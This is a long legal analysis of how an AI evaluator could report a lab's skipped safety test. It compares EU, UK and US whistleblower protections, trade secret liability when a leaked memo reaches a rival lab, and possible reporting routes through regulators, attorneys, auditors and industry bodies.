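If the evaluator in Dublin has an Irish employment contract and reasonably suspects a breach of Article 55, the best recipient is probably the AI Office, which has the power to investigate Lab A's model. Under the Whistleblower Directive, reports to EU bodies qualify for protection on the same conditions as reports to national authorities. Koivula and Koch expected national authorities to offer the strongest protection, but they wrote before the office launched its tool.

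The evaluator could also approach Ireland's Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who accepts reports from whistleblowers. A solicitor should check how Irish law implements the directive, since Koivula and Koch warn that some member states have done so imperfectly. The report could be:

> Lab A released its current model without running a safety test that I believe Article 55 of the AI Act required. An internal release memo records this. Please treat any information about Lab A's testing as confidential.

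If the AI Office asked for proof, the evaluator could supply the redacted memo page on the skipped test, provided they reasonably believed this was necessary. Lab A couldn't use the NDA to punish the evaluator for reporting, and if it dismissed them, it would have to prove that it had a justified reason unrelated to the report.

But an American company might also try to sue in the United States, where a judge wouldn't have to apply the EU directive. The US immunity wouldn't cover a trade secret sent to the AI Office, so the evaluator should get US legal advice before sending the memo page. The short report avoids most of that risk because it contains no scores or training details.

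In London, the evaluator could start with a lawyer or Lab A's internal channel. If Lab A had misled consumers about the test, the Competition and Markets Authority, a prescribed person for consumer matters, would be a better choice than the government in general. If no prescribed person covered the problem, the evaluator would have to meet stricter conditions before telling anyone else. Those conditions would probably apply to telling the AI Office, because it isn't a British regulator.

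The evaluator would have little legal protection in either city for calling the friend at Lab B. In Dublin, the Whistleblower Directive wouldn't cover the call, and even if Article 5(b) defeated the trade secret claim, it might not stop a contract claim or a dismissal. In London, the evaluator would have to show that telling a rival was reasonable and wasn't for personal gain.

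## When the report goes to a rival company

Suppose the evaluator emails all 12 pages of the memo to the friend at Lab B, with a note saying that Lab A skipped its promised test. The evaluator asks for nothing in return and hopes that Lab B will press Lab A to run the test. Everyone involved works in California. The evaluator has probably misappropriated a trade secret by sending the training details. Whether Lab B also misappropriates it depends mainly on what its staff do next.

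### What the evaluator is liable for

The federal definition of misappropriation (govinfo) has no exception for good intentions. The evaluator learned Lab A's training details under a duty to keep them secret, and disclosed them without consent. Once Lab A proves the details are a trade secret, it needs to show little else. The federal immunity doesn't cover the email because a rival isn't a permitted recipient. If the evaluator sent the same memo to the state Attorney General the next day, the immunity could protect that disclosure but not the earlier one to the rival. Lab A could also sue for breach of the NDA and of the duty of loyalty, and those claims can cover pages that contain no trade secrets.

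The email could also cost the evaluator a job at Lab B. A federal court can't keep someone out of a job merely because of what they know, but it can set conditions if there is evidence that they threaten to misuse a secret. In xAI's dispute with its former engineer Xuechen Li, a court barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its information had been deleted. OpenAI then withdrew his job offer, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*.

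A safety motive helps the evaluator most when a court decides how much they must pay. Exemplary damages require misappropriation that is both wilful and malicious, and someone who only wanted Lab A to run a missing test can plausibly deny malice. But this argument can fail, because courts don't always require spite. ALTO Litigation's *January Trade Secrets Litigation Brief* reports that the Fifth Circuit recently upheld more than $100 million in punitive damages against Tata Consultancy Services, partly because of the company's intentional disregard for the owner's rights.

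### Does a safety motive defeat a criminal charge?

Section 1832 requires prosecutors to prove two things about the evaluator's state of mind. One is that the evaluator intended the offence to injure Lab A or knew that it would. A safety motive does little to help the evaluator here, because anyone who sends a company's training settings to a competitor knows it will put the company at some disadvantage.

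The other requirement is an "intent to convert" the secret to the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. Motive matters much more here because, in the text on govinfo, knowledge is enough for the injury, but the statute mentions only intent for the benefit. Section 1831, on economic espionage, applies to a person "intending or knowing" that the offence will benefit a foreign government. Congress could have used the same words about economic benefit in section 1832 but did not. The evaluator can therefore argue that knowing Lab B might profit isn't the same as intending it to.

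Prosecutors could answer that the difference is smaller than it looks. In a 2014 summary, the Congressional Research Service said the thief must be *aware* that the misappropriation will injure the owner to the benefit of someone else. Juries also infer intent from what people do. If the evaluator had sent only the page about the skipped test, a jury could easily believe that safety was the purpose. But the evaluator also sent the training settings, which don't help prove that Lab A skipped a test, and a prosecutor would ask why. A message asking about vacancies at Lab B would strengthen the prosecution's case, because the "anyone" who benefits can be the evaluator.

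A genuine safety motive is therefore a good defence to the criminal charge but a poor one to the civil claim. Recent AI prosecutions have involved very different facts. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of seven counts each of trade secret theft and economic espionage. He had copied 1,255 internal documents, and prosecutors said he was working for or founding technology companies in China at the time.

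### When receiving a secret becomes misappropriation

Lab B did not ask for the memo, and a ruling in xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that receiving it is not unlawful by itself. In the *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that acquisition under the DTSA requires active conduct, and that "mere passive receipt" of a secret is not enough. Otherwise, companies could be liable just for possessing information that someone else chose to send them.

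Another court might disagree. xAI cited *JustMed v. Byce* (2010), in which the Ninth Circuit interpreted Idaho's trade secret law and used a dictionary definition of "acquire" that includes coming into possession of something. Lin replied that the definition didn't address the difference between active and passive conduct. Lin's reading is fair, but no appeals court has yet endorsed it in this case.

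Receiving the memo passively also protects Lab B only for a short time. Using or disclosing the secret is a separate wrong, even if the company did nothing improper to get it. If the friend forwards the memo to engineers who adjust a training run based on it, Lab B has used the secret.

#### What Lab B knew

xAI's case failed largely because it couldn't show what OpenAI knew. Li had given a presentation about his work while OpenAI was recruiting him, and the first page of his slides said "confidential material". xAI argued that the interviewers, who worked in the same technical area, must have realised that he was revealing secrets.

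Lin thought there were innocent explanations. Li might have used the slides as notes without showing anyone the label. The interviewers might have thought the label referred to Li's own confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. Even if they understood that the material belonged to xAI, they might not have known that it was a trade secret rather than just sensitive. Li had refused to answer questions about what he shared, relying on his constitutional right against self-incrimination. Lin held that even if Li's refusal suggested he had shared secrets, it didn't show that OpenAI knew.

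Lab B couldn't offer any of these explanations. The memo is an internal document about an unreleased model, and the covering note identifies the company it came from. Lin contrasted xAI's allegations with *Genentech v. JHL Biotech* (2019), in which a company allegedly received a technical report with Genentech's name on it, marked "Confidential" and "Internal Only", and was told not to show it to others. The memo is much closer to that report than to Li's slides.

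#### Inducing a breach

"Improper means" includes inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy, so a company can be at fault before it receives anything. xAI's claim failed on this point too, because asking Li about his work did not show that OpenAI had encouraged him to reveal secrets. A February ruling had already rejected a similar argument based on the timing of several employees' departures and their encrypted messages with the same recruiter.

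Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), against OpenAI and two of its employees, describes much more specific requests. Apple alleges that Tang Tan, OpenAI's chief hardware officer and a former Apple executive, told candidates still working at Apple to bring "actual parts" to interviews for "show and tell", and that he used an internal codename to ask about the plan for an unannounced product. If Apple proves this, it will have evidence that OpenAI sought the information. xAI's case lacked such evidence.

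The same distinction applies to Lab B's reply. Lab B can tell the evaluator to contact their own lawyer without inducing anything, but if it requests the scores for the earlier versions, it is asking the evaluator to breach the NDA again. A job offer would also be risky. Lin noted that continued interest in a candidate could be evidence of inducement if the company knew that the candidate had revealed secrets, and Lab B would know that the evaluator had done so.

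#### Proving use

Lab A would struggle to prove that its training details had influenced Lab B's model. Sarah Tishler, the Beck Reed Riden lawyer who wrote the firm's analysis, points out that even the developers of large models can't fully explain how the models work. An outsider can sometimes recognise a copied design in a machine, but would find it much harder to trace one setting through a training process with thousands of others.

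Courts can rely on circumstantial evidence that a competitor used trade secrets. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), WeRide, a self-driving car company, showed that a competitor had demonstrated advanced driving abilities only ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert said this was too fast for independent development. The competitor had also put its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide. The court granted an injunction.

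This kind of evidence could hurt Lab B even if the lab is innocent. AI developers often improve their models suddenly, and an improvement a few weeks after the memo arrived would look suspicious. Lab B would want proof that its engineers had already planned the change, and their plans are easier to document on the day the memo arrives than during a lawsuit a year later.

### How much the memo could cost

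A court can award Lab A its actual loss, plus any unjust gain to Lab B that the loss doesn't already reflect. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, it can add up to twice that amount in exemplary damages, and legal fees. The following example assumes that:

- the memo's launch date let Lab B release its own model first, and so win a customer who would have brought Lab A $10 million in profit; and
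- the training details saved Lab B $30 million in research.

| What Lab B does with the memo | Lab A's loss | Lab B's additional gain | Compensation | Maximum exemplary damages | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals it and uses nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Uses the launch date | $10 million | $0 | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |
| Uses the launch date and the training details | $10 million | $30 million | $40 million | $80 million | $120 million |

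Lab B also made a profit from the customer it won, but the table leaves this out because it came from the same sale that Lab A lost. If Lab A couldn't prove a loss or a gain, it could instead ask for a reasonable royalty, which is roughly what Lab B would have paid for a licence. In govinfo's text, the royalty is for unauthorised disclosure or use, so it wouldn't apply if Lab B only received the memo.

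The $30 million is the least certain number. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), the Second Circuit threw out an award of about $285 million for the defendant's avoided development costs, because the secrets had kept their value to the owner and an injunction had stopped further use. When courts do count the rival's gain, it can be the largest part of a claim. In a recent Delaware case about a former founder and two executives who started a competing business, the court found lost profits of about $900,000 but gains of $24.2 million, then doubled the total with punitive damages.

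Lab A could claim its $10 million loss from both the evaluator and Lab B, though it couldn't collect the same loss twice. The evaluator made no money from the memo, and few employees could pay even a small share of $10 million.

The table also leaves out what might be Lab A's largest loss. Suppose Lab B told customers about the skipped test, and customers worth $50 million in profit left Lab A. They would have left because Lab A broke its promise, and that fact probably isn't a trade secret, so the loss shouldn't count under the DTSA. Lab A could still try to recover it from the evaluator for breach of the NDA, or from Lab B for interfering with that contract. If the evaluator was mistaken about the test, Lab A could also sue Lab B for defamation.

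A company that commits trade secret theft also faces a separate criminal fine of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs the company avoided. If Lab B knowingly exploited the training details and saved $30 million in research costs, it could be fined up to $90 million.

### Trade secret lawsuits in 2026

Lab A would be suing at a time when companies readily bring trade secret cases. ALTO Litigation, citing the legal analytics company Lex Machina, reports that federal courts received more than 1,500 such cases in 2025, the most in at least a decade. Cases that went to trial between 2023 and 2025 took a median of 1,124 days. Juries in those years awarded more than $716 million in actual damages and $510 million in punitive damages. About 65% of cases probably settled, a lower share than in other civil litigation.

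AI companies have particular reasons to sue. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* cite fierce competition for engineers and the limited protection that other intellectual property law gives AI technology. The dismissal of xAI's case in June 2026 shows that a company can't win a suit against a competitor just because the competitor hired people who took files. The dispute between Apple and OpenAI shows how costly a case can become when the trade secret owner has more specific evidence.

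Apple sued OpenAI and two former employees in July 2026. It alleged that Chang Liu, an engineer who had left for OpenAI, used a flaw in Apple's login system to download dozens of confidential files while developing hardware there. Stanford law professor Mark Lemley told Reuters (*Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft*, 2026) that hiring hundreds of Apple's employees is legal in California. But he said OpenAI would have a problem if employees took confidential documents and OpenAI was using them.

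OpenAI denies the allegations. In *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), the company said it neither has nor wants Apple's trade secrets, and it published messages in which former colleagues asked Liu to help them find files for their work at Apple.

Much of the early dispute was about evidence. Apple says it wrote to OpenAI in February, before suing, to ask what precautions it was taking, and got no reply. After filing the lawsuit, Apple asked OpenAI to do five things to avoid a request for an injunction, according to 9to5Mac. OpenAI agreed to stop accessing Apple's information, halt any use or disclosure of it, and preserve evidence. The companies couldn't agree on forensic inspections or a search of OpenAI's systems.

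By September, Apple was accusing OpenAI of letting evidence be destroyed (Claims Journal, *Apple Accuses OpenAI of Destroying Evidence in Exchange of Barbs*, 2026). The judge later called Apple's concerns about preserving some evidence "well-taken" and ordered OpenAI to produce documents faster (Law360, *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case*). In October, he said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). In November, Apple said the court had already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information.

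On 27 November OpenAI countersued, accusing Apple of the same kind of wrongdoing. OpenAI said Apple had rehired a former employee who spent six months at OpenAI and had access to its plans for future devices. In October, OpenAI had told the court that an employee who returned to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts. Apple said then that its own investigation had found no OpenAI information. Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026) reports that OpenAI also accuses Apple of encouraging staff to use personal devices and accounts for work, then making it hard for them to separate work from personal material when they leave. OpenAI argues that this lets Apple accuse almost any departing employee of theft.

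No court has decided whether either company stole anything, and Apple's case is due for trial in July 2027. Neither side's claims involve a safety report. But if Lab A discovered the evaluator's email, it could describe the memo in the same terms Apple and OpenAI use for each other's files, and Lab B would have to explain every copy.

### May Lab B give the memo to a regulator?

A rival that learns about a safety breach may want to report it. If it sent the memo to the California Attorney General, it would still be disclosing Lab A's secrets without consent, while knowing how it got them. The federal immunity protects "an individual", which probably excludes companies.

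Companies may have had more protection before 2016, because the original exception for reports to the government did not say who had to make them. In 2016, Congress replaced it with a cross-reference to the new immunity, which excludes "the disclosure of a trade secret in accordance with subsection (b)" from the federal statute. Lab B could argue that this wording covers a kind of disclosure, regardless of who makes it. But subsection (b) begins with "an individual", so it is hard to say that a company's disclosure is in accordance with it. Even if the argument succeeded, it would defeat only federal claims, and Lab A could still sue under California law.

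Lab B could also invoke the public interest privilege that some state courts recognise. The privilege is not limited to individuals, and it fits a company that reports a danger to an official and makes no commercial use of the secret. The First Amendment right to petition the government is another possible defence, although it is better established against antitrust claims than against trade secret claims. Lab A might also struggle to prove any loss if the official kept the memo confidential.

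Lab B can avoid most of this uncertainty by reporting the breach without the memo. This would also keep Lab A's secrets out of a government file that other competitors might ask to see, because SB 53's exemptions from public records requests don't appear to cover one company's report that another skipped a test. Lab B's lawyers could write:

> Lab B has received information that Lab A released its current model without running the safety test described in its published framework. We have not verified this. Outside lawyers are holding a document that may contain Lab A's trade secrets, so we have not attached it. Your office can ask Lab A for its dated test records, or send us a formal demand for the document.

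The Attorney General can then get the evidence from Lab A. If the office demands the memo from Lab B, the lawyers would be responding to a legal order, which is much easier to defend than volunteering the document. They could also ask a court to decide what they must hand over.

#### Competitors who sue for the government

The False Claims Act lets "a person" sue on the government's behalf, and that includes a company reporting a competitor's fraud. The complaint stays under seal for at least 60 days while the government investigates. If the suit succeeds, the company that sued normally gets between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers, depending partly on whether the government takes over the case.

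Island Industries, an American maker of pipe fittings, sued a rival importer, Sigma, under the False Claims Act, alleging that Sigma had made false statements to avoid anti-dumping duties on fittings from China. The government didn't take over the case, so Island pursued it alone. A jury found Sigma liable, and in 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld a judgment of about $26 million.

The case shows that Congress doesn't object to competitors reporting each other, even for profit. But it is a limited model for AI safety. Like the evaluator, Lab B could use the Act only if Lab A had defrauded the government. Also, competitors can often detect customs fraud lawfully, such as by buying the product and checking where it was made, whereas a skipped internal test leaves little evidence outside the company.

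That makes a leaked memo tempting, since a complaint under the Act must describe the fraud in detail. The seal would not necessarily protect Lab B if it used the memo. The immunity for sealed filings is also for individuals, so a company can bring the lawsuit but would lack the immunity an individual whistleblower would have for the same complaint. Lab B's lawyers should base the complaint on what they can learn lawfully.

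### PepsiCo and McLaren

Two well-known cases show how differently a rival can respond to an insider's approach.

In May 2006 PepsiCo received a letter in a Coca-Cola envelope. The writer, who called himself "Dirk", claimed to be a senior Coca-Cola employee and offered to sell confidential information. PepsiCo gave the letter to Coca-Cola, which called the FBI. An undercover agent posing as a PepsiCo representative then paid $30,000 for documents and a sample of an unreleased product. "Dirk" was Ibrahim Dimson, and his source was Joya Williams, a secretary at Coca-Cola's headquarters. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Eleventh Circuit upheld prison sentences of eight years for Williams and five for Dimson.

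The sellers were still criminally liable even though PepsiCo never bought the secrets, because conspiring to steal a trade secret is a crime. PepsiCo faced no claim. Its choice was easy because the sellers offered it stolen secrets without alleging any wrongdoing by Coca-Cola. The case is therefore a good guide to handling a sales offer, but a less complete guide to handling a safety warning.

Nigel Stepney, who worked for Ferrari, gave the rival Formula 1 team McLaren both a warning about Ferrari's car and secret Ferrari information. In March 2007 he told McLaren's chief designer, Mike Coughlan, about a device on the floor of the car that might break the rules. McLaren asked the sport's governing body, the FIA, whether such a device was allowed. The FIA tightened its test, and Ferrari changed its car. McLaren's head, Ron Dennis, later defended this first contact as whistleblowing.

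McLaren would be a model for Lab B if the contact had ended there. It asked the regulator a technical question that the regulator could answer by inspecting cars, and it didn't need to hand over any of Ferrari's documents. McLaren's managers told Coughlan to end the contact and blocked Stepney's emails, but the two men met in Spain in late April, and Coughlan obtained a dossier of about 780 pages on Ferrari's car. Ferrari found out after Coughlan's wife took the dossier to a copy shop, where a suspicious employee alerted the team.

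The FIA's World Motor Sport Council considered the case twice. In July 2007 it held that McLaren had broken the rules because Coughlan possessed Ferrari's confidential information. But it imposed no penalty, because it found insufficient evidence that the team had used the information to interfere with the championship.

Then emails emerged that McLaren's test driver, Pedro de la Rosa, had exchanged with Coughlan and with another McLaren driver, Fernando Alonso. Three days after the season's first race, de la Rosa had emailed Coughlan to ask about the weight distribution of Ferrari's car so that McLaren could try it in its simulator. In its decision of 13 September 2007, the council also cited at least 288 text messages and 35 phone calls between Coughlan and Stepney. It concluded that information had reached other people in the team and given McLaren some advantage, even if nobody could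 measure it. The council removed all of McLaren's points in that year's constructors' championship and fined it $100 million, less the income it would lose without those points.

The dossier made the scandal public, but the emails did more to bring about the fine. They also show that the leaking of secrets began within days of the warning, well before Coughlan had the dossier. A rival that has just received a useful tip can easily ask the source for something else, and once it asks, it is no longer a passive recipient.

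The council applied the rules of a sport, not trade secret law. Its first decision treated possession as a breach, whereas Judge Lin wrote that mere possession isn't misappropriation. The council could also punish McLaren without proof that it had copied any part of Ferrari's car. A US court would want more evidence before awarding damages, but the same emails would be strong evidence that McLaren had sought the information.

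### What Lab B's lawyers should do

Lab B's lawyers need to keep the warning without letting the company benefit from the secrets. If they delete the email, they may destroy evidence. If they leave it in an ordinary inbox, anyone with access might use it. They should take the following steps, starting on the day the email arrives:

1. Tell the friend to stop reading, forward nothing and discuss the contents with nobody except the lawyers.
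2. Preserve the original email, along with a record of who opened it and when, and suspend any automatic deletion.
3. Move the memo to outside lawyers who don't advise on Lab B's products, and remove access for everyone else.
4. Forbid staff to ask the evaluator for more information, to pay for what has arrived or to discuss a job.
5. Keep anyone who read the training details or the launch date away from related work until the lawyers have assessed the risk.
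6. Save a dated record of Lab B's own research plans and experiments.
7. Search for other copies, and check later that people have followed these instructions.

The sixth step lets Lab B answer the argument that succeeded in *WeRide*. If its model improves ten weeks later, it can show which experiments its engineers had already planned. The seventh is based on what happened at McLaren, where the chief designer ignored a sensible instruction from managers. Searching messages between the friend and the evaluator would be intrusive, but without the search Lab B can't honestly say that it has no other secrets.

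The lawyers should send the evaluator one reply:

> We represent Lab B, not you. We have restricted access to your email, and Lab B will not use the attached document. Please send nothing more. We may have to reveal your identity if a court orders us to. If you suspect a violation of law, please ask an independent attorney how to report it.

The reply shouldn't thank the evaluator for the document or say that more evidence would be useful. It also shouldn't promise secrecy, because messages to Lab B's lawyers aren't protected the way messages to the evaluator's own attorney would be, and Lab A could demand them in a lawsuit.

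Lab B's lawyers can then send the Attorney General the letter without the memo. They should first check whether the suspected breach falls within the office's powers. If Lab A made its promise only in a private contract, the lawyers may have no public authority to report the breach to.

#### Whether to tell Lab A

PepsiCo's example suggests that Lab B should also tell Lab A. That would let Lab A contain the leak and make it harder to accuse Lab B of malice. It would also prevent a situation like the one Apple describes, in which the owner writes to a competitor, hears nothing and treats the silence as suspicious.

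But Williams and Dimson wanted money, whereas the evaluator wanted a company to keep a safety promise. Telling Lab A could end the evaluator's career. If only five people at Lab A had access to the memo, even its title might identify the sender. Lab A would also learn that someone had noticed the skipped test, and might alter its records before an investigator asked for them.

The DTSA doesn't expressly require a company to alert the owner when it receives a leaked secret, so Lab B has some choice about timing. The better order is usually to report the suspected breach to the authority first, ask whether telling Lab A would interfere with an investigation, and then tell Lab A soon afterwards. The notice can come from the outside lawyers and leave out the sender's name:

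> Lab B has received an unsolicited document that appears to contain your confidential information. We are holding it securely. Our product staff do not have access to it, and we will not use it. Please contact us about its return.

The lawyers must confirm that each sentence is true before sending it. If an engineer has already read the training details, the lawyers need to say so or leave out the sentence about access, because a false assurance would harm Lab B more than a delay. They also shouldn't return the only copy while an investigation or a lawsuit is likely, but they can offer to keep it sealed until Lab A and the authority agree on what to do with it.

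If Lab A asks who sent the document, the lawyers can refuse to answer unless a court orders them to. That gives the evaluator time to find an attorney, but little protection. Lab A can search its own systems for the email, and the laws that protect employees who report to the Attorney General don't cover those who report to a rival instead.

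## Passing reports between AI developers lawfully

Lab B has a legitimate reason to care whether Lab A skipped the test. It may be delaying its own release to run the same test, and it won't keep doing that if it suspects that its rival has stopped. A leaked memo is a dangerous way to find out. It is therefore tempting to conclude that every report from one lab to another must pass through a regulator or a neutral body. The argument has four steps:

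1. A report of Lab A's breach contains Lab A's trade secrets.
2. Giving those secrets to a rival is misappropriation, and the federal immunity doesn't cover it.
3. The immunity does cover a confidential report to a third party that doesn't compete with Lab A.
4. A report can therefore lawfully reach Lab B only through a regulator or a neutral body.

This is roughly right about the evaluator's 12-page memo but wrong as a general rule. Some reports contain no secrets, and an owner can agree to a disclosure, even to a rival. The immunity covers disclosures to officials and attorneys, and most neutral bodies are neither. Even a regulator that lawfully receives a secret may have no right to pass it on to Lab B.

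### Reports that contain no trade secret

The evaluator's one-sentence report about the skipped test probably doesn't contain a trade secret. If it doesn't, the evaluator could tell Lab B without misappropriating anything, Lab B could repeat the sentence to a regulator, and neither would need immunity from a trade secret claim.

Even when the report contains no trade secrets, the NDA or the duty of loyalty may forbid the evaluator from telling a rival. An intermediary can be useful in that case, because Lab A may be unable to enforce the NDA against a report to the Attorney General.

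The distinction between trade secret law and the NDA matters when designing a reporting scheme because only Congress can add rivals to the immunity's list of recipients, but Lab A can change its own NDA at any time. If the NDA let staff tell anyone about a broken safety commitment, they could tell Lab B directly.

If Lab B doubted the sentence, the evaluator might be tempted to prove it by revealing a secret. McLaren's contact with its source at Ferrari also began with a harmless warning. A direct report is safest if Lab B asks the evaluator nothing and takes its questions to Lab A or an authority.

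### Why neutrality earns no immunity

The immunity depends on the recipient's legal status. An official qualifies even if they dislike the company, and so does an attorney, even though they take the insider's side. An independent safety organisation does not qualify, even if it has excellent security and no stake in the outcome. Its best argument is that it was passing the report to an official "indirectly", but that argument is untested and wouldn't cover sending the report to Lab B.

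A neutral body can get legal protection in other ways. It can employ attorneys who represent the insider and keep the evidence from colleagues outside the legal team. A government can run the body, so that the people who work there are officials. Or the company that owns the secrets can agree to let its employees bring reports to the body.

The last of these was the idea behind "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter from June 2024. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns about risk with the company's board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

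The signatories addressed their proposal to companies, not Congress. If Lab A adopted it, an evaluator who followed the process would be disclosing information with Lab A's permission. If Lab A didn't, the independent organisation would have no special status. The signatories also accepted that companies have trade secrets to protect and that, once an adequate process exists, insiders should use it first. If the process failed, they wanted companies to tolerate public disclosure, but they did not ask for a right to inform competitors.

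The letter left the hardest practical questions open, including who would run the organisation and what it could do after confirming a concern. If the organisation could only write back to Lab A's board, it would add little to an internal hotline.

### What an owner can agree to in advance

Under the federal definition, disclosing or using a secret is misappropriation only if the owner has not given "express or implied consent". The criminal offence likewise requires a lack of authorisation. Lab A can consent to disclosure to anyone, including Lab B.

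Consent also fills two gaps in the immunity. Lab A can waive the NDA because it is the other party to that contract. Consent also doesn't require a suspected violation of law, so it can cover reports about a purely voluntary promise.

AI developers already share valuable information with competitors when they think it is worthwhile. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He admitted that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Anthropic's chief science officer replied by publishing his own company's figures (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). An employee who had sent either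 set of figures to a competitor a month earlier could have faced a lawsuit.

Lab A can consent only to the disclosure of its own secrets. If the memo also contains a chip supplier's confidential prices, the supplier can still object. Unlimited consent would be risky for Lab A too, because an owner who reveals a secret to people with no duty to protect it can lose trade secret protection for it. A sensible agreement therefore names the recipients and requires them to keep the memo confidential.

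The strongest objection to relying on consent is that a lab expecting to break its promises won't sign an agreement, or will define the permitted reports so narrowly that they are useless. Managers might also write less down if they knew an outsider could read it. Consent works best between developers that intend to keep a commitment but don't trust each other to do so.

### Comparing the routes to Lab B

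Five routes could take the evaluator's information at least part of the way to Lab B. The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Route | Legal cover for the insider | Speed | What Lab B finally learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator | The federal immunity, if the insider suspects a violation of law | Months or years | Whatever the regulator publishes or proves in court |
| The insider's attorney | The immunity for telling the attorney, but not for telling Lab B a secret | Days | At most, an unverified statement without secrets |
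| An auditor under contract | Lab A's consent | Weeks, or the date of the next audit | Whether Lab A passed, if the contract allows the auditor to say |
| An industry body | Its members' consent, if their agreement covers insiders | Days or weeks | Whatever the members have agreed to share |
| A sealed lawsuit | The immunity for an individual's sealed filing, or a court order to produce evidence | Usually years | The outcome, while only its outside lawyers see the secrets |

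#### A regulator

A regulator can often demand Lab A's records, but it may not be able to share them. The federal Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. § 1905, *Disclosure of confidential information generally*) makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal certain business information they learn through their work "to any extent not authorized by law". The Act covers companies' processes and operations as well as their trade secrets. An offender can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. A Federal Trade Commission official who phoned Lab B to describe the memo would be taking a serious risk.

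The Act does not apply to state officials. California's Attorney General must follow state law, including SB 53's requirement to consider the risk to trade secrets before sharing a report with other parts of government.

*Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (Morten, 2023) argues that federal agencies have far more power to publish secrets that companies give them in confidence than lawyers have usually assumed. The usual assumption is that agencies can't disclose these secrets, as the blog Written Description explains in *Do Federal Agencies Have More Power To "Break" Corporate Secrets* (2022), but the blog found the opposing argument "ultimately compelling".

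The Trade Secrets Act bars federal employees from disclosing trade secrets only when the disclosure is "not authorized by law". In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation can authorise disclosure if Congress gave the agency the power to issue that regulation. An AI regulator with such power could therefore write rules about what to release. Morten proposes bounded "gardens" of secret information, which an agency would open only to certain people for certain uses, so that noncommercial users could study the information without competitors exploiting it.

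Kapczynski would go further. In the UC Davis Law Review, she argues that governments can make companies disclose secrets as a condition of selling a product, whenever the information helps explain what the product is.

Companies could respond by voluntarily giving regulators less information. They could also argue that the government had taken their property without compensation. The *Monsanto* decision supports that argument if the government promised confidentiality, but not if the company submitted its data knowing that the agency could disclose it.

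Morten's proposal is more useful to safety researchers than to Lab B, because his gardens exclude commercial users like Lab B. He makes a good case for letting researchers study Lab A's unreleased test scores, but not for showing them to Lab B's engineers. Lab B doesn't need the scores, though, because a regulator can tell it what it needs to know by publishing a finding that Lab A broke its promise.

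The main objection to this route is that the regulator may do nothing. Harry Markopolos, who worked for an investment firm that competed with Bernard Madoff, studied Madoff's reported returns and concluded that they could not be genuine. He first warned the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2000. He had a rival's expertise and did not need a leaked document, but the agency did not investigate properly, and the fraud continued until December 2008. A regulator can also become too close to an industry if it depends on companies for technical advice or if its staff hope to work for them.

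#### What aviation can teach AI regulators

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then started a reporting programme, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the FAA handed the programme to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts confidential reports, removes details that could identify people or airlines, and shares the lessons with the whole industry. In return, the FAA generally doesn't penalise someone who promptly reports an accidental violation.

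The argument for compulsory intermediaries depends on the intermediary being both neutral and part of the government, as NASA is. If the evaluator sent a trade secret in confidence to a similar body for AI to report a suspected violation of law, the federal immunity could apply.

An AI version of the system would be more useful for near misses, such as a safety filter that failed by accident, than for Lab A's breach. Removing a company's name from a report conceals less in AI than in aviation, which has many airlines, because only a few companies build frontier models and perhaps only one released a model that month. The FAA's leniency also excludes deliberate violations, and a manager at Lab A chose to skip the test.

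#### The insider's attorney

An attorney can write to Lab B within days without naming the evaluator. But the immunity wouldn't protect either of them if the letter revealed a trade secret, so the attorney could send only the same one-sentence report. The evaluator's NDA also applies to the letter, because the attorney is acting on the evaluator's behalf.

The attorney also can't make Lab A produce records. This route is most useful as a first step toward another, since the attorney can decide which authority to approach and which pages it needs.

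#### An auditor under contract

An auditor works with Lab A's consent. Lab A can let the auditor inspect its test records, interview its staff and tell the other labs whether Lab A passed. The audit contract can also require the auditor to accept reports from insiders.

The weakness is that auditors have an incentive to please the companies that pay them. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work.

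A two-year experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, suggests a partial solution. Normally, factories chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI labs could copy this by paying into a shared fund that assigns their auditors. But checking whether a lab ran a complex safety test takes more judgment than measuring smoke, so the improvement might be smaller.

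A House bill that would require outside audits had not reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

#### An industry body

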